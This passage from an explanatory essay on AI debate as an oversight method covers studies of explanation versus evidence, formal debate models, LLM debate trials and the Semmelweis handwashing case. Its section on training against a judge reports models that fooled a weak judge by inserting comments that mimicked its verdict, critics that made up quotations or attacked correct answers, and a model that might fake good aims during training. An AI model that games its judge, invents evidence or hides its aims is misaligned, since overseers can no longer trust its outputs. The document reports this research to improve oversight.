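The result changed when another 20 students saw all eight types of support for an opinion on the same page and were encouraged to compare them. Genuine evidence now averaged 3.72, clearly higher than the 3.12 for causal stories. The students gave the highest rating, 4.66, to field studies with random assignment. Brem and Rips concluded that people understand the difference between explanations and evidence but rely more on explanations when they have little else to go on.

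Another experiment fits this reading. Ten people said what evidence they would use to support their opinions, and 34.8% of the usable answers were genuine evidence. Among ten others, who could imagine having any information they wanted, the figure was 57.6%. The later *Explanation and Evidence in Informal Argument* (2000) reports four more experiments and similarly concludes that people use explanations in place of missing evidence. It also reports that merely mentioning a source of data can change how people evaluate an argument.

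The side-by-side result is encouraging for debate because a debate judge also sees two cases together. But in Brem and Rips's experiment, everything on the page supported the same opinion, and nobody was trying to win. In a real debate, a judge might see a good story for one answer and a bare report of data for another, both worded to persuade.

In *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, Tešić and Hahn (2023) measured how adding an explanation changes people's confidence in a claim. Their scenarios included the claim that the Black Death ended mostly because of quarantines. Half the participants read only the claim. The other half also read that people avoided the infected, stayed at home or, if they were rich, escaped to the country. This explanation describes how quarantine might have worked but includes no data on whether it did. Among 130 participants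 and five such scenarios, average confidence in the claim was 58.9% without an explanation and 70.0% with one.

An explanation also made the speaker seem more reliable. In a smaller experiment with 52 people, in which one character explained the claim to another, the explanation raised the speaker's rated reliability from 45.0% to 58.4%. In the largest experiment, with 959 people, the speaker was either an expert or someone with no special knowledge:

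| Average confidence in the claim | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert speaker | 49.0% | 60.3% |
| Expert speaker | 64.8% | 70.0% |

Tešić and Hahn found that a non-expert with an explanation was nearly as convincing as an expert without one. A debater can therefore seem more credible just by offering an explanation, which matters when a judge has to fall back on credibility. But Tešić and Hahn used explanations that other people had already rated as good, and their study included no opponent to criticise them. They also cite Davoodi and Lombrozo (2022), who found that admitting to having no explanation can affect how much people believe a claim, and that the effect differs between subjects.

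Poor explanations can be persuasive too. In a 2008 study, Weisberg and others gave people descriptions of psychological phenomena followed by good or bad explanations. According to *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, the good ones gave a mechanism and the bad ones only restated the finding. Some versions also included neuroscience that added nothing to the reasoning, and non-experts found the bad explanations significantly more satisfying with it than without it. Tešić and Hahn suggest that readers may have taken the neuroscience as a sign of a knowledgeable source.

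Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, followed this up with 322 people who rated single explanations. They gave better ratings to longer explanations and, independently of length, to those with neuroscience. Another 255 people compared a good explanation with a bad one, which is closer to what a debate judge does. According to *Idea Technology and Ideology*, they usually picked the good one, except when only the bad one contained neuroscience. Seeing both sides together may therefore help less when only the worse side has impressive technical detail.

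The effect is not equally strong everywhere. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, note that most attempts to repeat the early findings on neuroscience and brain images had failed. In their two experiments, people found a neuroscience study persuasive when its result agreed with what they already believed and criticised the identical study when it did not. A judge with strong opinions might therefore be hard to sway with an invented mechanism, but would be unreliable because those opinions would affect how they assessed the evidence. All these participants were people, and a language model acting as judge might weigh mechanisms and data differently.

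### What a debater gains by inventing a mechanism

A dishonest debater that makes up a mechanism can make its answer more believable and itself seem more reliable. It also has plenty of freedom in what to make up. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier findings that people prefer explanations that are longer, mention more causes, or attach an empty label to what they are supposed to explain. The 2019 rules limit each argument to 250 characters, which leaves little room for a long explanation but enough for an empty label of a word or two.

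The honest debater is in an even weaker position if it has only observations. Barnes and colleagues noticed that debates seemed to go worse when the dishonest debater made a compelling case and the honest one could only attack it, so they wanted both debaters to build a case of their own. An honest debater without an explanation can fill its side of the transcript with observations, but it has no competing account of why what it observed happens.

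A made-up mechanism has steps that the honest debater can attack, so it is riskier for the dishonest debater than an unexplained claim. How serious the risk is depends on how much the honest debater knows.

In a dispute about whether the lower end of a hanging slinky stays still for a moment after someone lets go of the top, the dishonest debater argues that gravity pulls on every turn, that nothing holds the slinky up after its release, and that every turn must therefore start to fall at once. This sounds reasonable, and the first statement is true, but an honest debater who understands the physics will challenge the second. The stretched turns above the lower end are still pulling it upwards. The dishonest debater loses because the debate has narrowed to this one small step, and the judge can feel that kind of pull by stretching a spring between two hands.

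An honest debater that has only watched the films can tell that the conclusion is wrong for the slinkies in them, but not which of the three statements to challenge. All three may sound right to the judge. If the debater guesses and challenges the statement about gravity, it loses the next round and, under the 2019 rules, the whole debate.

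## Debates in which the judge sees only selected facts

A debater that has no explanation can still show the judge observations, and it will pick the ones that help its case. Suppose two debaters have the records of 1,000 trials of a medical treatment, and each may show the judge five of them. One debater says that the treatment works 90% of the time, and the other says 50%. The records contain 900 successes and 100 failures if the rate is 90%, and 500 of each if it is 50%. In both cases, the first debater shows five successes and the second shows five failures, so the judge sees the same results.

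Even if the dishonest debater never lies, a judge who forgets that the debaters chose these records can be badly misled. In a random sample of ten, five successes and five failures would be about 165 times as likely at a rate of 50% as at 90% (0.5¹⁰ against 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵). An undecided judge who treats the records as a random sample would therefore become more than 99% sure of the 50% answer, even when it is false. If the judge remembers the selection, the records provide no evidence for either rate, because the debaters could find these ten at both.

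The selected records are informative only when one debater has too few supporting records to show. If the treatment had failed just twice in 1,000 trials, the second debater could show only two failures.

### A world made of features

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) built a mathematical model called feature debate, in which the judge sees only the facts that the debaters select. They were inspired by an experiment in which Irving and colleagues had debaters reveal single pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge.

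In the model, a world is a list of features w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on, each a number between 0 and 1. In the treatment example, each trial is a feature, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The question asks for the value of some function f of the features, such as the success rate. Both debaters know the whole list. Each states an answer between 0 and 1, and then reveals one feature in each of N rounds, so the judge learns 2N features in all. The judge knows in advance how probable every possible world is, updates on the revealed features, and ends with an expected value for f, written f̂. If the answers were a₁ and a₂, the first debater receives

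|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second receives the same amount with the opposite sign. Each debater therefore wants the judge to finish close to its own answer and far from its opponent's.

One important assumption is that the debaters never lie about a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge can check one feature per debate. Another is that the judge ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal, as the judge who was misled about the treatment did.

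Once the answers differ, one debater tries to push f̂ up and the other down. Speaking last is an advantage. Let L be the final value when the debater pushing down speaks last, and U the final value when the debater pushing up does. Kovařík and Carey prove that if a random draw decides who starts, the best answers are exactly those between L and U. The debate's error can therefore be as large as the distance from the true value to the farther of L and U, and the debate reliably produces the truth only if L and U both equal the true value.

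This is guaranteed when the answer depends on no more than N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone. The guarantee fails if the answer depends on even one more. Suppose the question is whether ten particular trials all succeeded. Each had an even chance of success, and all ten did succeed. In five rounds, the honest debater can reveal five of the successes, while the opponent reveals irrelevant trials. The judge then gives a 1/2⁵ chance, or about 3%, that the other five all succeeded, so the opponent is close to winning without having produced any evidence.

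The figure of 3% assumes that the result of one trial gives no information about another. Suppose instead that the judge starts by considering every success rate for the treatment equally likely. If the judge then takes the five successes as a fair sample, the chance that the next five trials all succeed is 6/11, or about 55%. The judge's estimate from the same five facts therefore depends on how the judge thinks the trials are connected.

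When a claim has no explanation, debaters usually disagree about how the observed cases are connected to new ones. Someone who has watched ten slinkies fall wants to know how far those falls are evidence about an eleventh. The judge in the model starts with the correct probabilities, including the connections between cases, so the theorems assume that the judge already knows how to generalise.

### Two switches and one light

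A fact can also be essential but uninformative on its own. This happens with exclusive-or questions, where the answer is yes when exactly one of two facts is true. For example, a staircase light may have two switches and be on when exactly one of them is up.

| First switch | Second switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Off |
| Up | Down | On |
| Down | Up | On |
| Down | Down | Off |

Suppose the judge considers all four rows equally likely, and the first switch is up and the second down. With one round, the honest debater can show that the first switch is up. This rules out the bottom two rows, but the light is on in one of the remaining rows and off in the other, so the judge stays at 50%. Showing the second switch instead would also leave the judge at 50%. The opponent reveals something irrelevant, the colour of the wallpaper. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the best answer for both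 debaters is ½, even though the light is either on or off. A second round would solve the problem, because the honest debater could show both switches.

The judge's confidence can also swing widely as facts are revealed. Suppose a light is on when an odd number of three switches are up, and each switch is independently up only 5% of the time. All three happen to be up, so the light is on. Before hearing anything, the judge thinks there is about a 14% chance that the light is on. After learning that one switch is up, the judge expects the other two to be down and raises the estimate to about 90%. It falls to 5% when the judge learns that a second switch is up, and rises to 100% after the third. A judge who stopped after two switches would be 95% confident that the light was off, which is wrong.

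A dishonest debater can also waste the honest debater's turns. It might point out that the camera that filmed a slinky had a faulty clock, which is true and sounds serious. The honest debater must then use a turn to show that somebody corrected the timings afterwards. In the model, one distraction can use up several of the honest debater's turns, and the judge may run out of patience before the debate returns to the question.

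Kovařík and Carey suggest that if reversing the speaking order makes a large difference to who wins, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. But a debate can also fail to track the truth when the order makes no difference. In the one-round debate about two switches, the judge ends at 50% whoever speaks first, and in the treatment debate, the judge sees the same ten records in either order.

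### Evidence that adds up

Debate looks more promising when each fact is a separate pro or con. For a yes-or-no question, Kovařík and Carey assume that the facts are independent of one another once the answer is fixed. Each fact then shifts the judge's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds in favour of one answer) by a fixed amount, and the shifts add up. Both debaters reveal their strongest facts, and the speaking order no longer matters. The error in the judge's final log-odds is the difference between the two sides' unrevealed evidence.

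That difference can be large. If the choice is between a success rate of 90% and one of 50%, each success shifts the log-odds by ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, towards 90%, and each failure shifts them by ln(0.5/0.1), or about 1.61, towards 50%. Five successes and five failures together shift them by 5.1 towards 50%, which gives the odds of 165 to 1 mentioned earlier. The full records, with 900 successes and 100 failures, shift them by about 368 towards 90%.

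Debate is much more accurate when a few known facts largely determine the answer. In another version of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature. The first feature can account for at most half of the possible variation in the answer, the second at most a quarter, the third at most an eighth, and so on. By the reasoning in Kovařík and Carey's proof, the error after 21 rounds is at most one sixteenth of that variation. A choice between two cars may roughly fit this version if price and safety matter far more than the rest, but a question that depends on a thousand equally important trials does not.

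The debaters could also get around the limit on records by making claims about totals. The model leaves out such high-level claims, though Kovařík and Carey think they are probably critical to debate's success. Suppose the dishonest debater says that 500 of the 1,000 trials succeeded, when 900 did. The debaters can keep halving the list, as in the debate about prime numbers. After at most ten halvings, the dispute is about a single record, which the judge can look up.

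A debate can settle what the patient records contain, as long as both sides can see all of them, but not whether the next patient will respond as the earlier ones did.

### A judge who expects the debaters to select

Economists have studied what a decision-maker can learn from people who may hide facts but cannot fake them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, by Milgrom and Roberts (1986), shows that competition between such people is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose a company can prove that its treatment works 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, whichever is true. A company with a rate of 90% will prove it, so the judge can infer that a silent company's rate is lower. That gives a company with a rate of 70% a reason to prove its rate too, and the judge can then infer that a company that stays silent has a rate of 50%. This works if the judge knows that the company has the figure and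 wants it to look high, and is sceptical enough to infer the lowest rate from silence.

Two parties with opposed interests can make up for a less sophisticated judge, provided that one of them can prove the whole relevant truth. If the judge is about to settle on a wrong figure, one party would gain by proving the right one. This condition fails when the judge sees only five records, because no selection of five can prove a success rate. The hope behind debate is similar, and feature debate also requires that one debater can reveal everything that matters.

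Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, look at debates that are too short for this. Imagine five equally important considerations, each of which favours one debater. The debater with at least three on its side should win, but the judge has time to hear only one from each. A judge who simply counts them gets a tie every time. The judge can do better by announcing in advance which replies will count:

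| If the first debater cites | The second must reply with |
|---|---|
| Consideration 1 | 2 |
| Consideration 2 | 3 or 5 |
| Consideration 3 | 4 |
| Consideration 4 | 2 or 5 |
| Consideration 5 | 1 or 4 |

The second debater wins if it can truthfully give one of the listed replies, and otherwise the first debater wins. For example, if considerations 1, 2 and 4 favour the first debater, it cites number 1. The only permitted reply is number 2, which the second debater cannot use because it favours the first. Five considerations give 32 possible situations, and this rule picks the right winner in 29 of them. It fails when only 1 and 2, only 3 and 4, or only 1, 3 and 5 favour the first debater.

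Here the judge learns from the second debater's inability to make a particular reply. But to design such a rule, the judge must already know which considerations matter and how much. Someone with no theory of springs could not write the table for a dispute about slinkies. A simpler remedy for the 1,000 trials is for the judge to draw the records at random instead of letting the debaters choose them.

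### Stories that the judge cannot read

Many trials of debate with language models have also given the judge only selected facts. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael describes the usual design. The debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge cannot read the story but sees quotations that the debaters choose, each guaranteed to be genuine. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one.

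Michael's team first ran this setup with human debaters, including half of New York University's debate team, and judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in the human consultancies to consultants who obscured relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote the passage the other side wants to hide.

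*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Khan and others, used language models as debaters. As the debaters became better at winning, the judges became more accurate. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the consultants became better at winning, but Michael points out that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy look worse than it had to. A follow-up, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), trained the judge to have well-calibrated confidence and the debaters to win. Stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts, and Michael says no other method in the study showed a significant improvement of this kind.

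The benefit was less clear when the judge could see everything. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions involving images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned a side. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped in the hidden-text tasks and had mixed results elsewhere.

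Part of the early success may therefore have come from giving the judge information it lacked. Questions about a story suit this well, since the answer often depends on a few sentences that either debater can quote. The treatment debate has no record that could settle the question in this way. The guarantee that quotations are genuine also serves the same purpose as the model's assumption that nobody lies.

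### One critic, on code, logic and mathematics

In 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested whether debate helps when nothing is hidden. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, decides whether it agrees with the solution and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. The preprint, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, covers 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The later version, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds more than 700 competition mathematics problems.

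The main measure is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares three conditions, in which the judge sees the solution alone, the solution with the proposer's defence, or a debate between proposer and critic. The last column gives the change in ordinary accuracy between the defence and debate conditions.

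| Task | Debater / judge | Solution alone | With defence | Debate | Accuracy change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 |
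| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 |

The gain in accuracy is statistically significant for five of the eight pairs: both on logic, the first two on mathematics, and the larger Qwen pair on code. That last pair scored 0.661 with the solution alone and 0.833 with debate. The accuracy figures are useful because a critic of the original post objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are evenly split. On mathematics, some of the apparent benefit of debate comes from the harm done by a one-sided defence. With the gpt-oss pair, a judge who saw only the solution did as well as one who saw a debate.

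In their preprint, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. In the critic-judge pairs where debate helped, the critic mainly stopped the judge from approving wrong solutions. It could point to errors that a weaker model can check, such as an input that made a program fail or a square that did not fit the pattern.

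Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the trials are evidence that one good criticism can help, but they provide little evidence about narrowing a dispute over many rounds. Judges also often followed the critic when it was wrong. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong, although the wrong criticisms probably concerned harder problems.

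### What debaters learn when they train against a judge

Debate is meant as a training method, and models may find the judge's weaknesses during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics using reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more likely. The reward came from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which judged whether each final answer was correct. In one version the judge saw only the solution, and in the other it also saw a criticism from a second copy of the model.

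Without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that imitated the judge's verdict. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

This result required a limit on the length of criticisms. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, the critic routinely made up quotations. The judge was easily swayed even though it had the real text. Letting the solver reply made the judge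 considerably more reliable. Feature debate assumes that a judge will catch and punish lies, but these runs show that a weak judge may not.

Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work by Wells and others, published as an update in July 2026. Wells and others trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on easier mathematics problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack correct solutions in harsh language, and the judge increasingly rejected them. When the critic had two turns, it learned to call the solution correct in the first and condemn it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The solver still had a reason to improve, because a correct solution remained its best option even when it was likely to lose.

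The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same pressure without training. It sampled 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and up to 50 criticisms of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side used its most successful ones. On programming problems, picking the solutions the judge liked best increased the judge's approval but lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but picking the most effective criticisms did not clearly improve it further. The benefit again seems to come from having a criticism at all, at least at this scale.

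### Claims that the judge can neither check nor look up

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial closest to a contest of bare assertions. The judges had no source text and knew little about the subject. The trial used 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair concerned whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

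About half of the human judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Their accuracy as a group rose significantly, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. A single adviser, who argued for the right statement half the time, left accuracy almost unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among language models, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop was not quite significant.

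People can therefore learn something from competing assertions that they cannot verify, though 57.6% accuracy is far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues wanted. Judges were more accurate when they were highly confident. Judgements with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of the judgements in that analysis.

Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a different statement from the one they had seen debated, which tests whether a judge can apply what they learned to a related question. These judges answered correctly 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The answers were still matters of record that an expert could look up.

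The table sorts the trials by how someone could check the answers.

| Trial | How someone could check the answers |
|---|---|
| *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | From quoted evidence |
| *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* | From quoted evidence |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | From quoted evidence in the hidden-text tasks; step by step in mathematics, coding and logic |
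| Elasky and colleagues | Step by step |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Step by step |
| Wells and others | Step by step |
| Arcadia Alignment | Step by step |
| Carro and colleagues | From outside records, which the judges did not have |

None of these trials required anyone to generalise from past cases to a new one without an explanation. A single, narrow search of preprints from 2025 onwards for debates about forecasting questions found no such trial either, though one may still exist. Forecasts would be a good test, because the outcome eventually shows which debater was right even if nobody can say why.

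## Testing the claim when there is no explanation to test

Time will show whether a forecast was right, and many other unexplained claims can be tested much sooner. An opponent who has no reasoning to attack can offer a rival account of the same observations and propose a test for which the two accounts predict different results. If the judge can see the result, the debaters have narrowed their dispute after all. This is the best reason to doubt that debate must fail on unexplained claims, and an episode in medicine illustrates how far this approach can go.

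### Two maternity clinics in Vienna

In the 1840s, Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics that usually admitted women on alternate days. Medical students trained in the First Clinic and midwives in the Second. Women in both died of childbed fever, an infection that can follow birth, but many more died in the First. Ignaz Semmelweis, who became an assistant physician there in 1846, later published the numbers in *The Etiology, Concept, and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861).

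| Year | Deaths in the First Clinic | Deaths in the Second Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1841 | 237 of 3,036 (7.8%) | 86 of 2,442 (3.5%) |
| 1842 | 518 of 3,287 (15.8%) | 202 of 2,659 (7.6%) |
| 1843 | 274 of 3,060 (9.0%) | 164 of 2,739 (6.0%) |
| 1844 | 260 of 3,157 (8.2%) | 68 of 2,956 (2.3%) |
| 1845 | 241 of 3,492 (6.9%) | 66 of 3,241 (2.0%) |
| 1846 | 459 of 4,010 (11.4%) | 105 of 3,754 (2.8%) |
| 1847 | 176 of 3,490 (5.0%) | 32 of 3,306 (1.0%) |
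| 1848 | 45 of 3,556 (1.3%) | 43 of 3,219 (1.3%) |

In March 1847, Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife cut him during an autopsy, and his illness looked like childbed fever. The students often came to the First Clinic straight from dissecting corpses, which the midwives did not do. Semmelweis suspected that the students' hands carried something from the corpses to the women. From mid-May, he made everyone wash their hands in chlorinated lime solution before examining a patient.

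Imagine a debate in Vienna at the end of 1848. The honest debater says that the washing prevents deaths and admits to not knowing why. (Semmelweis had a little more to offer, since he could say where the harmful matter came from, though not how it made anyone ill.) The dishonest debater says that the washing makes no difference, and so needs another reason why more women had died in the First Clinic. In *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966), Carl Hempel describes several that Semmelweis considered:

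| Rival account | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Something in Vienna's air causes the fever | Both clinics suffer equally | The First Clinic lost far more women, while those who gave birth in the street on the way there did better |
| The clinic is overcrowded | The more crowded clinic has more deaths | The Second Clinic was more crowded |
| A priest who walks through the wards ringing a bell frightens the patients | Deaths fall if he comes silently by another route | They did not fall |
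| Women in the First Clinic give birth lying on their backs | Deaths fall if they lie on their sides, as in the Second | They did not fall |
| Students examine the women roughly | Deaths fall if fewer students carry out fewer examinations | They fell for a few months, then rose higher than before |

Each rival explanation implies a prediction, which gives the judge something small to check. To rule out overcrowding, the judge only needs to know how many patients each clinic had. The honest debater's claim had no steps to argue about, but the debaters can argue about one of these predictions per round.

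The account that blames rough examinations shows the risk of deciding too early. The hospital reduced the number of students and examinations late in 1846, and in February 1847 the First Clinic lost only 6 of 312 mothers (1.9%). A judge who decided then would have accepted the wrong account, but in April the clinic lost 57 of 312 (18.3%).

The dishonest debater can use the same figures to argue against the washing. In June 1847, the first full month of it, the clinic lost 6 of 268 mothers (2.2%). That rate was far lower than April's but no better than February's, when nobody was using chlorine. Semmelweis had acted after an unusually bad month, so deaths would probably have fallen anyway. A whole year of low deaths is much harder to explain this way. From 1841 to 1846, the First Clinic's yearly death rate never went below 6.9%. In 1848, with washing all year, it was 1.3%, the same as in the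 Second Clinic.

The judge also has to avoid overestimating how much evidence the table contains. The infection passed from patient to patient, so the deaths came in clusters. Counting every birth as a separate trial ignores this clustering and makes it seem that chance would almost never produce such a large difference between the clinics. A cautious judge could instead treat each year as a single trial. The First Clinic had the higher rate in all six years before the washing began, which would happen one time in 64 if each year were a fair coin toss.

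By the end of 1848, a judge could reasonably have concluded that the staff's hands were killing women in the First Clinic and that chlorine prevented it. The judge would not have needed germ theory, and Louis Pasteur did not identify the bacteria until about thirty years later. But the judge could not have ruled out sources of harm other than corpses, because the Second Clinic, where nobody dissected, still lost 691 of 17,791 mothers between 1841 and 1846.

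In the autumn of 1847, Semmelweis and his colleagues disinfected their hands and examined a woman with a festering cancer of the cervix. They then examined twelve other women after only an ordinary wash. Eleven of the twelve died, and Semmelweis widened his account to include decaying matter from living patients. Until then, the evidence had supported washing with chlorine after dissection, but nobody knew what the chlorine removed, so nobody could say when else it was needed.

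Ruling out rival explanations is only as reliable as the list of rivals. A dishonest debater who has run out of specific rivals can still blame "some other difference between the clinics". The judge could refuse to consider a rival unless its defender says what result would count against it. This rule would make vague doubt less useful to a dishonest debater, but it would also silence an honest one who rightly suspects a problem and cannot name it.

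The Vienna debate also had more evidence than most, with two similar clinics, years of records and a hospital that could change one thing at a time. The 2019 rules would need an extra move to let a debater request an experiment. People still tell this story because Semmelweis was right about handwashing, so it is a poor guide to how often unexplained claims turn out to be true.

### Whether a judge should demand a mechanism

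In 1965, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill, whose research had helped link smoking to lung cancer, gave a lecture on when an association is good enough evidence of a cause. *The Environment and Disease: Association or Causation?* lists nine things to look at, including the strength of the association, whether different researchers find it in different places, whether the supposed cause comes before the effect, whether larger doses have larger effects, and what happens when somebody removes the supposed cause.

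Biological plausibility is on the list too, but Hill called it "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because it depends on what biologists know at the time. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who mocked the idea that a ship's passenger could catch typhus from the vermin on sick people, though body lice do spread typhus. Hill treated none of the nine considerations as indispensable or as proof.

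In the Vienna case, this approach favours the honest debater. The difference between the clinics was large, and the lasting fall in deaths followed a deliberate change, the introduction of handwashing. Judging by plausibility would have favoured the other side, because many doctors blamed the fever on influences in the air.

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson take a stricter view in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007). The Russo–Williamson thesis is that to establish a causal claim in medicine, researchers normally need both evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. An association alone may come from a hidden common cause, like family income in the comparison of schoolchildren, and a mechanism may have no overall effect because another process cancels it out.

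Supporters of the thesis can point out that handwashing won general acceptance only after germ theory supplied the mechanism. Critics can reply that doctors should have accepted it sooner. The two sides are closer than they appear, because a debater can have evidence that some mechanism exists without being able to describe it. In 2011, Phyllis Illari similarly distinguished what evidence is about from the method that produced it. A good experiment can then support both parts of the thesis. If deaths fall whenever staff wash their hands and rise whenever they stop, something must connect the two.

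A plausible mechanism can also lead to a wrong conclusion. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which can lead to sudden death, so they seemed certain to save lives. In a randomised trial that Echt and colleagues reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. A debater who cited only these figures, with no explanation for them, would have been right to dispute an opponent's argument from the textbook mechanism.

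A debate judge usually has an easier task than establishing a cause, since the judge only has to pick the answer more likely to be true. That favours Hill's approach when the dispute is about cases like those already observed. Russo and Williamson's demand makes more sense when a debater wants to apply the result somewhere new, as the deaths after the cancer examination suggest.

### What a fresh sample buys

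When the dispute is about how often something happens, the judge can ignore the records the debaters chose and collect new ones. Suppose one debater says a treatment works 90% of the time and the other says 60%. The judge arranges 20 new trials and will accept the 90% figure if at least 16 succeed. If the true rate is 90%, the chance of 15 or fewer successes is about 4.3%. If it is 60%, the chance of 16 or more is about 5.1%. The judge therefore has about a 5% risk of error whichever debater is right, and doesn't need to know how the treatment works.

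The number of trials the judge needs rises quickly as the two answers get closer together. To separate 90% from 85% with the same risk of error, the judge needs roughly 470 trials. A dishonest debater can therefore force the judge to run many trials by giving a false answer close to the truth, although such an answer also does less harm.

Rare failures also take many trials to find. If a system fails on average once in 10,000 uses, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is 0.9999ⁿ, which drops to 5% when n is about 30,000. In general, a judge who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about three times as many trials as the average number of uses per failure.

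This arithmetic applies to the claim that an AI system is safe because it passed its tests. The claim is often unexplained, since the developer may not know why the system behaves well. Suppose the system passes 1,000 tests without a failure. A system that fails 0.3% of the time would have a 5% chance of also passing them all, and it would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the judge can set the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in 10,000 uses, or 100 in a million, which is still not very reassuring if one failure could be catastrophic.

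These limits also assume that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which people will use the system. Suppose that 99% of its uses resemble the tests and 1% do not. The 30,000 results limit the failure rate in the first group to about 0.01%, but the system could fail every time in the second. Its overall failure rate could then be about 1%, a hundred times the apparent limit. More tests of the same kind would not help, because none of them would come from the second group.

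An AI system may even behave differently because it is no longer in training. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, addresses this problem in its outline of how a developer could argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument requires the system to make mistakes in only a small share of cases, both in training and in use, but a model might only pretend to have the right aims during training. The team therefore proposes continuing to judge and retrain the system through debate while people use it, so that the sample also includes cases from use. It also limits the argument to settings where a few mistakes can do little damage, and does not think anyone could yet make the argument convincingly.

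An opponent can do better than random sampling when it has an idea of where the claim is false. Suppose a debater says that when any slinky is dropped, its lower end stays still until the rest collapses onto it. An opponent who suspects that a bobbing slinky behaves differently can ask the judge to drop one while it is bobbing. Because the opponent does the searching, the judge may need only one observation to refute a false claim. If the opponent finds no counterexample, the claim could still be false.

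### Judges who can query the world

Complexity theorists have used oracles to study this division of labour. An oracle answers queries without showing how it reached its answers. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses one to represent human judgement, search results, and observations from a camera or sensor. An experiment such as dropping a slinky fits this description well, because it produces a result but no reasons for it.

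The basic version of their debate has three steps:

1. The first debater writes out a long procedure in full, including its prediction of what the oracle would answer each time the procedure consults it.
2. The second debater names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, with at most one query to the oracle, and decides the debate on the result.

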